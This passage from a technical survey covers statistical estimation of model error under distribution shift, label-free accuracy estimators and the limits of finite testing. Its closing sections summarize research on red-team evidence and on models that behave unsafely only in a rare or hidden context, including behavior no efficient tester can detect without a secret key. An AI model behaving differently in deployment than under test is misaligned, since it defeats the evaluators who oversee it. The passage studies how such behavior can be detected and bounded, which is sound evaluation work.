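Suppose $\lambda_T$ is 1 per cent and both $\lambda_S$ and $\mathrm{opt}$ are 0.1 per cent. Refusing up to 5 per cent of source patients limits the error to 5 per cent plus $\varepsilon$. Refusing only 2.5 per cent raises the limit to 9 per cent, because the accepted part of the target can then contain a higher concentration of the source patients that the program gets wrong.

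### When the labels change and the inputs don't

None of these tests detects a change in the diagnoses if the images stay the same. With new labels, however, a hospital can certify a program that answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. The hospital counts the mistakes among the confident answers and approves the threshold if there are few enough to rule out an error rate above the limit.

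*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often such a certificate can be obtained. Suppose the error rate among confident answers must be at most 10 per cent and is actually 5 per cent. If the allowed risk of approving a bad threshold is 5 per cent, the evaluator needs 179 labelled confident answers for an 80 per cent chance of a certificate. Certifying 50 groups of patients at once takes 450 answers in each group, or 13,407 in each if the true error rate is 9 per cent.

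The next simulation changed only the labels. A network sorted requests to a digital assistant by purpose, again with a limit of 10 per cent on the error rate among its answers. The simulation left the requests as they were and turned a fraction of the network's confident correct answers into errors. Because the requests did not change, the importance weights are all 1 and reweighting has no effect. When the fraction was 5 per cent, recalibration with new labels left 91.3 per cent of the answers correct, but the network answered only 51.7 per cent of requests, roughly half as many as before. At 10 per cent, none of the 150 runs produced a certificate, and the system declined every request. Raising the confidence threshold can't help much then, because about a tenth of even the most confident answers are wrong, which is already the limit.

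A change in class frequencies was easier to repair. When 30 per cent of requests were outside the network's range, 75.3 per cent of its answers were correct under the old threshold. Reweighting with the exact class frequencies raised this to 93.5 per cent, and the network answered 45.5 per cent of requests. With estimated weights, it answered 68.7 per cent of requests, but only 86.7 per cent of its answers were correct, below the required 90 per cent.

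Smaller changes in the labels can go unnoticed for a long time. Priye and colleagues also ran a monitor that labelled 5 per cent of the traffic. It detected a 2.5 per cent label change within 2,000 probes only 11.3 per cent of the time.

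## How accurate are label-free estimates for trained neural networks?

The guarantees for the learners in the previous section don't extend to the large networks used to read X-rays. Researchers instead estimate these networks' target error from their outputs on unlabelled images. No theorem covers these estimates in general, so only experiments can show how accurate they are. The estimates are off by one to five percentage points on many standard test sets, and by twenty or more on others.

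### From confidence to error

A network turns its logits into a probability for each class, and the largest of these is its *confidence*. If 80 per cent of the answers with confidence 0.8 were right, and likewise at every other level, the error would equal 1 minus the average confidence. The *average confidence* method uses this value as its estimate. Because networks tend to be overconfident, the evaluator first applies *temperature scaling*, which divides all the logits by one number chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out source cases. The method assumes that confidence still matches accuracy after the shift.

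*Difference of confidences* relies on a weaker assumption. It estimates the target error as the source error plus the drop in average confidence from source to target, which is correct if the network is overconfident by the same amount on both distributions.

Garg and colleagues proposed a third method, *average thresholded confidence* (ATC). The evaluator finds the threshold at which the share of source cases with lower confidence equals the source error, and then counts the share of target cases below the same threshold. For example, suppose a program gets two of ten held-out source X-rays wrong, and its confidences are as follows:

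| X-rays | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Source | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.66, 0.58 |
| Target | 0.98, 0.96, 0.91, 0.85, 0.80, 0.74, 0.69, 0.65, 0.61, 0.55 |

ATC uses a threshold of 0.7 because two source cases fall below it, matching the number of source mistakes. Four target cases fall below 0.7, so ATC estimates the target error at 40 per cent. Average confidence on the target is 0.774, which gives an estimate of 22.6 per cent. Difference of confidences adds the 7.5-point drop in average confidence, from 0.849 to 0.774, to the source error of 20 per cent, giving 27.5 per cent.

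ATC's estimate is exact whenever the number of right answers below the confidence threshold equals the number of wrong answers above it, because the two then cancel. The low-confidence answers therefore don't have to be the wrong ones. ATC sets the threshold so that the two numbers are equal on the source data, and it assumes that they are also equal on the target data.

Garg and colleagues prove that the balance holds in a simple model with a misleading feature. Suppose the real evidence for the correct diagnosis varies evenly in strength between 1 and 5. A mark left by the scanner adds 2 when it points to the correct diagnosis and subtracts 2 when it points to the wrong one. The program is wrong when the total is negative, and its confidence grows with the total's distance from zero. When the mark misleads, totals range evenly from −1 to 3, so a quarter of the answers are wrong and a quarter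 of the totals lie within 0.5 of zero. When the mark helps, every answer is right and every total is at least 3. So for any share of misleading marks, the error equals the share of totals within 0.5 of zero. If marks mislead in 10 per cent of source cases and 90 per cent of target cases, the error rises from 2.5 to 22.5 per cent, and ATC estimates both correctly.

The result depends on the evidence being as strong in the target data as in the source data. If target evidence only ranges from 1 to 2, every misled answer is wrong, but only half of the totals for those answers lie within 0.5 of zero. The true error is then 90 per cent, and the ATC estimate is 45 per cent.

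In the experiments that introduced ATC, Garg and colleagues tested it mostly on image networks of two standard designs, DenseNet121 and ResNet50. On natural shifts of ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the average absolute difference between DenseNet's estimated and true error was 0.8 points with ATC and 6.0 with average confidence. But all methods did badly on *new subpopulations*, where a network that has learned "dog" from some breeds is tested on others. On the hardest of four such datasets, which contains images of non-living things, the average difference was 18.3 points with ATC and 29.9 with average confidence.

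Fitting a correction to labelled examples of other shifts helped only partly. On a dataset of living things, a linear correction fitted to shifts with familiar subpopulations reduced the estimation error of difference of confidences on new subpopulations from 24.4 to 13.3 points. ATC had an error of 10.2 points without such fitting.

### Agreement between networks

Another way to estimate error is to train two networks on the same data with different random seeds and count how often they disagree on target images. In 2021 a group led by Yiding Jiang showed that the disagreement rate equals the error if the training runs are collectively well calibrated. Suppose 90 per cent of training runs predict pneumonia for a certain type of image, and 90 per cent of those images do show it. A random run is then wrong with probability $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$, and two random runs disagree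 with probability $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$. If only 70 per cent of these images show pneumonia in the target data, the error rises to 34 per cent but the disagreement rate stays at 18 per cent.

The disagreement method also fails when the two networks are too similar. In *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (2023), Lu, Wang and colleagues started both networks from the same pretrained weights, as developers often do. On corrupted photographs from Tiny ImageNet, disagreement missed the true error by 33.6 points on average, compared with 13.0 for average confidence. The two networks probably made many of the same mistakes.

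Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use agreement in a way that allows for shared mistakes. Other researchers had already found that if one plots the source and target accuracies of many networks, the points often lie close to a straight line. (The scale is the *probit* $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve.) Baek and colleagues found that when accuracies lie on a line, the agreement rates of pairs of networks lie on nearly the same line. Agreement needs no labels, so an evaluator can proceed as follows:

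1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on source inputs and on target inputs.
2. Fit a line to the probits of these rates, with slope $a$ and intercept $b$.
3. Put each network's source accuracy into the line to get its target accuracy.

The source data were CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the target data had artificial fog added. The agreement line had slope 0.870 and intercept −0.239. A source accuracy of 95 per cent has a probit of 1.645, so the line gives a target probit of $0.870 \times 1.645 - 0.239 = 1.192$, which is an accuracy of 88.3 per cent. The line through the true accuracies gives 87.4 per cent.

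A refined version, ALine-D, also uses the agreement of the particular networks under test. Write $z_S(h)$ and $z_T(h)$ for the probits of network $h$'s source and target accuracy, and $g_S$ and $g_T$ for the probits of the pair's agreement rates. If accuracy and agreement share a line, then

$$\frac{z_T(h)+z_T(h')}{2} = g_T + a\left(\frac{z_S(h)+z_S(h')}{2} - g_S\right).$$

Each pair of networks gives one such equation, and solving for the unknown target accuracies requires at least three networks. Saved copies from a single training run can replace separately trained networks. Using these copies, ALine-D's estimates were off by 2.2 points on a re-collected CIFAR-10 test set and by 3.6 points on a re-collected ImageNet test set.

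Baek and colleagues tested the method on WILDS, a group of datasets with shifts that arise in practice. For satellite photographs taken in later years, the accuracy and agreement slopes were 0.952 and 0.954, and ALine-D's estimates were off by 1.3 points. Its estimates were off by 5.5 points for tumour slides from new hospitals, where neither accuracy nor agreement lay close to a line, and by 5.0 points for wildlife camera images. ATC's estimates were off by about 12 points for both the tumour slides and the wildlife images.

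An evaluator can check without labels whether the agreement rates lie on a line, which gives a warning in cases like the tumour slides. But inferring accuracy from agreement relies on past experience with neural networks. For random forests and several other kinds of model, Baek and colleagues found that the accuracy and agreement lines have different slopes. Agreement rates would also stay the same if every target label changed.

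### Using the class frequencies

Under distribution shift, a network often predicts one class far too frequently. An evaluator who knows how common each class is can detect this. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) bases an error estimate on it. The method, *confidence optimal transport* (COT), assumes that each class is as common at the target as at the source. It pairs the network's probabilities for each target image with a class label, using each label as often as it occurs at the source. The distance for a pair is the largest difference, across classes, between the network's probabilities and a list that gives the label probability 1 and every other class 0. COT chooses the pairing with the lowest average distance and uses that average as the estimated error.

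Suppose half the source patients have pneumonia. Among 100 target patients, a program reports pneumonia for 20 and calls the rest healthy, always with confidence 0.9. Average confidence therefore estimates the error at 10 per cent. COT assumes that the disease rate is the same as at the source, so it assigns 50 pneumonia labels. Thirty of them go to patients whom the program called healthy, and each counts as 0.9 of an error. The other 70 patients count as 0.1 each, which gives an estimate of 34 per cent. If half the target patients do have pneumonia, the program must have missed at least 30 of them, so an error of 10 per cent is impossible. But if the disease rate has fallen to 20 per cent, the program may well be wrong on only 10 per cent of patients, in which case COT's estimate is far too high.

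A variant called COTT replaces the average cost with a threshold on the costs, chosen on source data as in ATC. On new subpopulations of non-living things, Lu and colleagues report that estimates were off by 31.4 points for average confidence, 16.6 for ATC and 10.5 for COTT. Some of those shifts were catastrophic, and ATC estimated the error at about 0.1 when the true error was close to 1.

On four WILDS datasets, where class frequencies do change, no method won throughout. The table gives the misses that Lu and colleagues report, in percentage points:

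| Dataset | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC (entropy) | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour slides | 9.4 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Cell images | 5.2 | 7.5 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.6 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Online comments | 1.5 | 8.7 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

These numbers depend on the trained network as well as on the method. For the online comments, the average-confidence estimate was off by 1.5 points here but by 11.0 points in the experiments of Garg and colleagues, although both groups fine-tuned the same small language model, DistilBERT.

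### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods use more of the network's output or add a second model. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) uses the logits directly, because converting them to probabilities discards information about their size. It places anchor points among the logits and uses labelled source cases to learn whether answers near each anchor tend to be right. The estimated accuracy is the average probability of a right answer over the target cases. This assumes that answers with similar logits are equally reliable at source and target.

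On two groups of Amazon reviews from WILDS, ALSA's estimates were off by about 1 point and ATC's by nearly 6. On office objects photographed in different settings, ALSA was off by 7.8 points, COT by 11.4 and ATC by 41.6. For networks classifying research papers from different years, ATC was off by an average of 25.3 points over four network designs, compared with 1.3 for ALSA. Average confidence was off by 1 to 3 points on three of those designs, but by 30 on the fourth. ALSA did worse than ATC on the re-collected ImageNet test set, where it was off by 3.2 points and ATC by 0.8.

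*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve scores and found that the best combine confidence with *dispersity*, which measures how evenly the answers spread over the classes. The paper's preferred score is the *nuclear norm*, the sum of the singular values of the table of the network's class probabilities for every image. Scaled to a maximum of 1, the score is 1 for a yes-or-no network that is fully certain and gives each answer half the time. It falls to 0.89 if the certain answers split 90 to 10, to 0.71 if they are all the same, and to 0.5 if both classes get equal probability on every image.

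The nuclear norm tracks accuracy, but converting it into an error rate requires a line fitted to labelled data from other shifts. Across image collections and network designs, such a line explained 98 per cent of the variation in accuracy on average, compared with 89 per cent for ATC. The norm can also be used to rank competing networks. Across 45 networks for the tumour slides, its rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.77, compared with 0.11 for ATC and 0.05 for difference of confidences.

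Deng and colleagues tested large pretrained models that match images to text, such as CLIP. For one version of CLIP on corrupted ImageNet photographs, a line fitted to the nuclear norm explained 99 per cent of the variation in accuracy, and a line fitted to ATC explained 96 per cent. So confidence can remain informative for such models. But the nuclear norm is higher when a model's answers are spread evenly across classes, and it became unreliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one. At NIH, only 1.2 per cent of the X-rays were positive, so an accurate program would get a low dispersity score because nearly all its answers would be negative.

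A pretrained model can also serve as a second opinion. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, combine the tested network's probabilities with CLIP's, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident about an image. They measure how well the network's own probabilities agree with this mixture, and then set a threshold on source data as ATC does. The idea is that CLIP, trained on far more varied images, will often be right where the network is wrong. In 18 settings, with networks saved at various stages of training, the average misses were:

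| Method | Average miss (points) |
|---|---|
| Mixture with CLIP | 6.5 |
| COTT | 6.7 |
| COT | 7.7 |
| ATC (maximum confidence) | 8.5 |
| Average confidence | 12.3 |
| Disagreement | 14.9 |

The method's estimates were still off by only 8.1 points when random probabilities replaced CLIP's. Most of their accuracy therefore comes from the tested network and the threshold, and using CLIP reduces the error by about 1.5 points.

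Overall accuracy is also the easiest quantity to estimate. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, studied networks trained on unbalanced classes, including one for skin lesions that they tested on images from seven other collections. Such networks tend to be overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one. Using a separate threshold for each predicted class reduced ATC's average error in estimating accuracy from 4.4 to 3.5 points. But for *sensitivity*, the share of a class's cases that the network catches, existing methods were off by 20.4 points on average and the class-specific versions by 15.0. When the target data contained only the two rarest classes, even the class-specific versions were off by 21.7 points on overall accuracy.

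We can infer little about chatbots from the language results in these comparisons. DistilBERT is a small model that chooses from a short list of labels, such as star ratings. All the confidence methods above need a probability for each possible answer, and a chatbot that writes free text has no fixed list of answers. *Learning to Evaluate*, a 2026 paper on evaluation by meta-learning, trains a separate evaluator to estimate a model's performance from the differences between its outputs on training and target data. Such an evaluator probably works only on shifts like those it was trained on.

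### When the estimate moves the wrong way

Under some shifts, a network becomes more confident as it becomes less accurate. Suppose a network classifies medical images using only a mark left by one type of scanner. At the source, the mark is faint in half the images, where the network's confidence and accuracy are both 75 per cent, and clear in the other half, where both are 95 per cent. Its source error is therefore 15 per cent. At the target, the mark is always clear, but the scanner is now used mostly for healthy patients, so the network is wrong 95 per cent of the time. Average confidence gives an estimated error of 5 per cent, and ATC gives 0. Other networks that learned to use the same mark would make the same predictions, so comparing them would not reveal the error either.

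The program in Garg and colleagues' simple model also relied on a mark, but it used real evidence too, so its confidence fell when the two conflicted. A program that ignores the evidence has no such conflict to lower its confidence. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) describes how networks can learn to make confident predictions from misleading features alone. In simulations with clinical data, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that networks trained in the ordinary way relied completely on such a feature when its link to the diagnosis was extremely strong, and did worse than chance when the link was reversed.

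Wrong labels in the training data can reverse the relation between source and target accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained over 400 networks on satellite photographs in which the region of the world was correlated with the correct class. With correct labels, networks that did better at the source also did better at the target, despite this misleading correlation. When they corrupted labels with probability 0.5, the networks that fitted every training label, even the wrong ones, showed the opposite pattern. Choosing the network with the best source accuracy would then mean choosing one of the worst for the target. Among networks that didn't fit every label, the relation stayed positive but was weaker.

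Their theory explains this through *nuisance features*, which have nothing to do with the correct label. A network that memorises wrong labels must give weight to many such features, and small shifts in all of them can add up to a large change in its output. Suppose a linear classifier gives weight 0.1 to each of 100 nuisance features, and its total for a correctly diagnosed patient is at most 2. In the target data, each feature falls by 0.5 on average, with an independent standard deviation of 1. The total then falls by 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so the diagnosis almost always flips. By Sanyal and colleagues' theorem, the probability of a wrong answer is at least 98.9 per cent. With only 25 such features, the total would fall by 1.25 on average.

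In linear experiments with wrong labels, larger training sets raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy, because the model had more wrong labels to memorise and used more nuisance features to do it.

### The shifts that benchmarks contain

Researchers need target labels to measure an estimate's error. The easiest way to get them is to blur or darken images whose labels they already know, which leaves the class frequencies and the meaning of the labels unchanged, as COT assumes. Re-collected test sets are designed to resemble the original. Neither method is likely to reverse the correlation between a scanner mark and the label. Even collections of real shifts may not include such reversals. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark built to study them, notes that the WILDS satellite images differ between training and test mainly in when they were taken, and do not reverse the misleading correlations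 in the training data. Sanyal and colleagues had to add the regional hint and the wrong labels themselves.

The mix of datasets can also determine which method looks best. Over all 18 settings, Li, Zhao and colleagues' mixture with CLIP has an average estimation error 0.2 points lower than COTT's. Without the four settings based on CIFAR images, COTT does better, with an average error of 5.2 points compared with 6.9 for the mixture. The choice of networks also affects the results. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, COTT's estimates were off by 1.7 points in Lu and colleagues' tests of fully trained networks, but by 9.6 points in the later comparison, which included networks from earlier in training.

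The good results are consistent with the theorem that unlabelled inputs can't identify the target error under unrestricted shift. The theorem's proof compares cases where the same images have opposite labels, whereas each benchmark task has only one set of labels. A low average estimation error is therefore evidence about the shifts researchers have met so far, and it applies to a new hospital only if the shift there is similar.

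### Judging an estimate for a new hospital

To rely on one of these estimates, a hospital needs information that it can't get from its unlabelled X-rays. It needs to know whether its radiologists define pneumonia the same way as the source's, since definitions differed across the hospitals in Zech and colleagues' data. For COT, it also needs the disease rate. In the earlier example, the estimate is 34 per cent if half the patients are sick and 10 per cent if a fifth are. For any method that uses confidence or agreement, it needs to know whether the program might be using something other than the lungs, such as the type of scanner, and whether that feature is still linked to the disease in the same way.

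A record of past estimates at comparable hospitals is more useful than a benchmark average. Suppose the developer has used the same method at 19 other hospitals and later checked each estimate against diagnoses. If those hospitals and the new one are like random draws from a single population, there is at most a 5 per cent chance that the error in the new estimate will exceed the largest of the 19 earlier errors. If the new hospital is the first to use a different scanner, this bound may not hold.

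As with reweighted estimates, the hospital can detect a gross failure using a few dozen diagnoses from its own patients. It can also use the network's confidence as the label-free guess in prediction-powered inference. A misleading scanner mark can then make the estimate less precise but can't bias it.

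## Can finite testing certify a model for many deployment conditions?

A vendor that sells one X-ray diagnosis program to 100 hospitals would like to test it once and state its error at all of them. Suppose the program is finished, and the evaluator can run it on any X-ray and knows which images occur at each hospital, how often they occur and what the correct diagnoses are. Only the program's behaviour is unknown. Even so, the number of tests required ranges from little more than one hospital would need to more than anyone could run.

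Wu and colleagues call a set of such conditions a *task family*. Each task specifies an input, or a distribution of inputs, and a rule for scoring the output. A *capability* is any quantity that depends only on how a model's scores are distributed on the tasks in the family. It could be the list of a program's error rates at the 100 hospitals, the highest of those rates, or the number of ten-digit sums that a chatbot gets wrong. The evaluator makes finitely many queries, which may depend on earlier answers and may lie outside the family, and then reports an estimate $\hat C$. The evaluation succeeds with tolerance $\varepsilon$ and confidence $1-\delta$ if, for every model $f$ in a stated class,

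$$\Pr\,[\,d(\hat C, C(f)) \leq \varepsilon\,] \geq 1-\delta.$$

Here $C(f)$ is the model's true capability and $d$ measures how far the estimate is from it. When the capability is a list of error rates, $d$ is the largest gap between the estimated and true error rates at any hospital. This resembles the definition of estimability in the first section, except that the estimate must now work for every model in a class instead of every distribution in a collection.

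### Conditions that have nothing in common

If the $m$ hospitals see entirely different kinds of patient, an evaluator may need on the order of $m/\varepsilon^2$ tests. In Wu and colleagues' proof, each hospital has a single image, which shows a healthy patient. The program's answers are random, as chatbots' answers often are. It calls hospital $i$'s image positive with probability $\tfrac12 + 2\varepsilon$ or $\tfrac12 - 2\varepsilon$, depending on a separate coin toss for each hospital. Estimating every error rate within $\varepsilon$ would reveal all $m$ coin tosses. Determining one toss takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ tests at that hospital, and tests elsewhere give no information about it. With far fewer than $m/\varepsilon^2$ tests in total, at least one hospital gets too few.

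For 100 hospitals and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, testing each one separately takes 1,659 labelled images per hospital, or 165,900 in total. In the worst case, no method can reduce this total by much more than a logarithmic factor. Estimating only the highest error rate isn't easier. If 99 hospitals have an error rate of 40 per cent and one may have a rate of 60 per cent, the evaluator has to test all of them to find out.

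### One test for many hospitals

Real hospitals share many kinds of patient, so one set of test images can serve several of them. The evaluator draws images from a single distribution $q$ and estimates hospital $i$'s error by weighting each mistake by $p_i(x)/q(x)$, where $p_i$ is the hospital's own distribution. As with reweighted source data, the variance is at most $1 + \chi^2(p_i\|q)$ divided by the number of images. But the source distribution was given there, and here the evaluator can choose $q$ to suit all the hospitals. The best possible choice defines the *$\chi^2$-radius* of the family:

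$$V = \inf_q \max_i \chi^2(p_i\|q).$$

If all the hospitals are alike, $V$ is 0. If they have no images in common, the best $q$ gives each an equal share, every weight is $m$, and $V$ is $m-1$. Wu and colleagues' protocol needs on the order of

$$\frac{(1+V)\ln(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

tests. It splits them into blocks, averages the weighted mistakes in each block and takes the median of the averages, so that a few very large weights cannot ruin the estimate.

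Suppose that at each of 100 hospitals, 80 per cent of patients come from a population common to all, and 20 per cent are of a kind that no other hospital sees. Pooling the hospitals' patients equally gives $1+V \leq 20.8$, because each hospital's special patients make up only 0.2 per cent of the pool and get a weight of 100. The best $q$ takes only 28.6 per cent of its images from the common population and spreads the rest over the 100 special groups. The weights are then 2.8 and 28, and $1+V$ is 7.84. By Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the largest weight, about 55,000 tests are enough for all 100 hospitals, a third of what separate testing takes. (The constants in Wu and colleagues' own proof are several times larger and would wipe out the saving in this example.)

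They also prove that a protocol that draws its tests from one distribution needs at least on the order of $V/\varepsilon^2$ tests, provided that no weight is too large. Some such condition seems necessary, because the divergence can exaggerate the difficulty. If one in a thousand patients at some hospital belongs to a group that makes up one in a billion tests, the divergence is about 1,000, but ignoring that group changes the estimated error by at most 0.1 percentage points.

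The logarithm of $m$ is also unavoidable. In another construction, each hospital uses a different half of the same set of images, and the program errs slightly more often on one hospital's half. Every weight is 0 or 2, so $V$ is at most 1, but anyone who knows the error rates can still identify that hospital among the $m$. This identification requires $\log_2 m$ bits of information, and each test provides only on the order of $\varepsilon^2$ bits, so going from a thousand hospitals to a million about doubles the number of tests.

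The method also covers some infinite families. Suppose each patient record has 100 independent yes-or-no findings, all of which occur at the same rate within a hospital, and that a hospital's rate can be anything from 0 to 1. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the evaluator can replace this continuum with about 4,000 rates, chosen so that every possible hospital is within $\varepsilon/2$ in total variation of a hospital with one of those rates. A good $q$ gives each record a probability proportional to the highest probability it has under any rate from 0 to 1. No weight then exceeds about 13. In the earlier reweighting example with 100 findings, the second moment of the weights was 4.9 billion, because the evaluator had to use one hospital's records to judge another's.

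### Errors that hide among the untested inputs

An average error rate may be the wrong thing to certify. A program that calculates drug doses should perhaps never fail, and the claim that a chatbot can add covers all sums. In these cases, the family consists of every possible input, and the capability is the number of inputs on which the model fails.

Finite testing cannot establish this number for an unrestricted model, since any set of results is compatible with failure on everything untested. Wu and colleagues show that restricting the model to small Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates, does not help. Let the input have $n$ bits. If

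$$T\,(2M+1) \leq 2^{n-2},$$

then no evaluator with $T$ queries can estimate the number of failing inputs to within $M$ with probability 2/3 for every circuit whose size is some constant multiple of $n$.

A triage form with 40 yes-or-no findings has about 1.1 trillion possible records, each of which can be read as a binary number. One program could never fail, while another fails on a block of 274,877 consecutive numbers that starts at a random place. A million tests have at most a 1/4 chance of including a number from that block, however the evaluator chooses them. If they include none, the two programs give identical test results, so any estimate of the number of failures is off by more than 137,000 for at least one of them.

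The second program only has to check whether a record lies between two stored numbers, which takes few gates. Almost every record gets the same answer whichever block the program fails on, so even a million answers carry hardly any information about the program, although a few thousand bits can describe it.

If all records are equally likely, the faulty program fails on one in 4 million, and the million clean tests correctly certify a very low error rate. But the program is always wrong at a hospital whose patients' records all fall within the block. There are about 4 million separate blocks of this size, and a family that includes such a hospital for each block has a $\chi^2$-radius of about 4 million.

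Finite testing can certify a model when its possible errors have enough structure. Parity functions, whose errors could not be estimated from training data, are easy to test. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so 20 random tests have only about a one-in-a-million chance of missing a wrong one. To certify a claim about every input, the evaluator needs a reason to expect that a model that fails on one input would also fail on others.

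Testers can also look for failures deliberately, as when *red teams* try to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change an evaluator's beliefs. Suppose a model is either unsafe, giving harmful answers to 0.1 per cent of prompts, or safe, giving them to 0.05 per cent, and the evaluator considers both equally likely. If 520 random prompts produce no harmful answers, the probability that the model is unsafe only falls from 50 to about 44 per cent. If a deliberate search succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones, one failed attempt lowers that probability from 50 to 10 per cent. Random testing would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful answer to do the same. But a search that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model gives no evidence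 about which kind is being tested, even if its success rate is 90 per cent. The evaluator therefore needs to know how the search performs on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

### A context that is rare in testing and common in use

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies models whose behaviour changes in some particular context. A self-driving car may have met snow on very few of its test drives, and then a customer in a snowy region takes it out in snow every day. Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except in that context. The evaluator sees test results, but none from deployment. For at least one of the two models, the expected miss of any estimate of deployment error is at least

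$$\frac{\delta L}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

The letters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ have new meanings here:

- $m$ is the number of test cases, drawn at random from the test distribution.
- $\varepsilon$ is the probability that a test case has the special context.
- $\delta$ is the probability that a deployment case has it.
- $L$ is the difference between the unsafe model's average loss inside the context and outside it, with losses between 0 and 1.

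The proof is another two-world argument. With probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, no test has the special context, so both models give the same results and receive the same estimate. Their deployment errors differ by at least $\delta L$, so the estimate must miss the two errors by a total of at least $\delta L$. This argument would justify dividing by 2 instead of 4. Srivastava gets the smaller constant by counting only estimates that fall on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two errors.

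If each test drive has a 1 in 10,000 chance of snow ($\varepsilon = 0.0001$) and the evaluator runs 10,000 drives, the last factor, which is the probability that none of them has snow, is $0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or about 0.37. For a customer who always drives in snow ($\delta = 1$) and a car whose failure rate is 50 percentage points higher in snow than elsewhere ($L = 0.5$), the expected miss is at least 4.6 percentage points. About 30,000 drives would cut the factor to 0.05.

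Testing a model in the relevant context doesn't determine its deployment error either. If the car fails on 1 per cent of dry drives and 51 per cent of snowy ones, its error is $1 + 50\delta$ per cent, where $\delta$ is the fraction of the customer's drives that will be in snow, and the evaluator still has to know $\delta$. The bound shrinks to zero with more tests only because it compares two models whose deployment errors are known in advance.

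An evaluator who suspects that snow matters can simply test in snow. To make chosen tests useless, Srivastava hides the context in a scattered set that contains each input with probability $\varepsilon$. The evaluator doesn't know the set, so each new query hits it with probability $\varepsilon$, however cleverly the evaluator picks it. The bound for such an adaptive evaluator is

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}\,(1-m\varepsilon).$$

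This is tiny when $\varepsilon$ is small, because the hidden set is random and so on average also contains only a share $\varepsilon$ of deployment cases. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, $L = 1$ and 1,000 queries, it is about 0.002 percentage points, and with 10,000 queries it is zero. An evaluator who ignores the possibility of a hidden set misjudges the deployment error by only about $\varepsilon L$ on average. The theorem shows that hidden failures can be hard to find by choosing queries, but not that they make deployment much worse than testing.

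The gap between test error and deployment error can be large only if deployment cases concentrate on the failing inputs. In the example of the block of patient records, if the evaluator doesn't know a hospital's distribution and all its patients might fall within the block, the error there could be 0 or 1 even after a million clean tests. Srivastava also proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can have unsafe behaviour that appears throughout deployment but that no efficient tester can detect without a secret key.

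Access to a model's internals may help if the evaluator can train a *probe*, a classifier that detects the context from the model's internal activity. Suppose the probe fires on 85 per cent of cases with the context and 5 per cent of cases without it. If it fires on 30 per cent of deployment cases, the context occurs in $(0.30 - 0.05)/(0.85 - 0.05)$, or about 31 per cent of them. This is the same correction that recovered a hospital's disease rate under label shift. It requires unlabelled deployment cases, and the probe's error rates must be the same in deployment as in testing.

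### Programs that write

A program that writes radiology reports has no single error rate, but one way to judge it is to compare the distribution $q$ of its reports with the distribution $q^*$ of reports by good radiologists. *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) examines which measures of the difference an evaluator can use with only a finite sample from $q^*$.

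A measure $f(q, q^*)$ is *estimable* if a score computed from the sample is close to it, with high probability, for every $q$ and $q^*$. Often the evaluator only wants to pick the better of two models, which may be easier. A measure is *$c$-weakly evaluable* if some score does this up to a factor $c$. That is, when the score favours $q_1$ over $q_2$, then with high probability

$$f(q_1, q^*) \leq c\, f(q_2, q^*) + \varepsilon.$$

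If $c = 1$, the measure is *strongly evaluable*. Every estimable measure is strongly evaluable, because accurate estimates rank the models correctly. The converse is an open question.

Many useful measures are defined by a class of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a report mentions pneumonia or exceeds 100 words. The measure is the largest difference, over all tests in the class, between the share of the model's reports that pass and the share of radiologists' reports that pass. If the class has finite VC dimension, uniform convergence makes the measure estimable. If the VC dimension is infinite, the measure is 3-weakly evaluable, and the factor of 3 cannot be lowered. Total variation distance, which allows every possible test, is an example of the infinite case.

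The factor of 3 comes from using only one test, the one on which the two models differ most. The evaluator measures the fraction of the radiologists' reports that pass this test and picks the model whose pass rate is closer. Suppose the better model is at distance $D$ from the radiologists and the evaluator picks the other one. The better model's pass rate is within $D$ of the radiologists', and the chosen model's is at least as close, apart from sampling error. The two pass rates therefore differ by at most $2D$. Since the models differ most on this test, they are at most $2D$ apart, so the chosen model is at most $3D$ from the radiologists.

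With 2,952 reports and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this selection method works with 95 per cent confidence. If the better model is 4 points from the truth, the chosen one is at most 17 points away. But the evaluator has no estimate of the better model's distance from the truth, so the guarantee covers only the choice between models and doesn't certify either of them.

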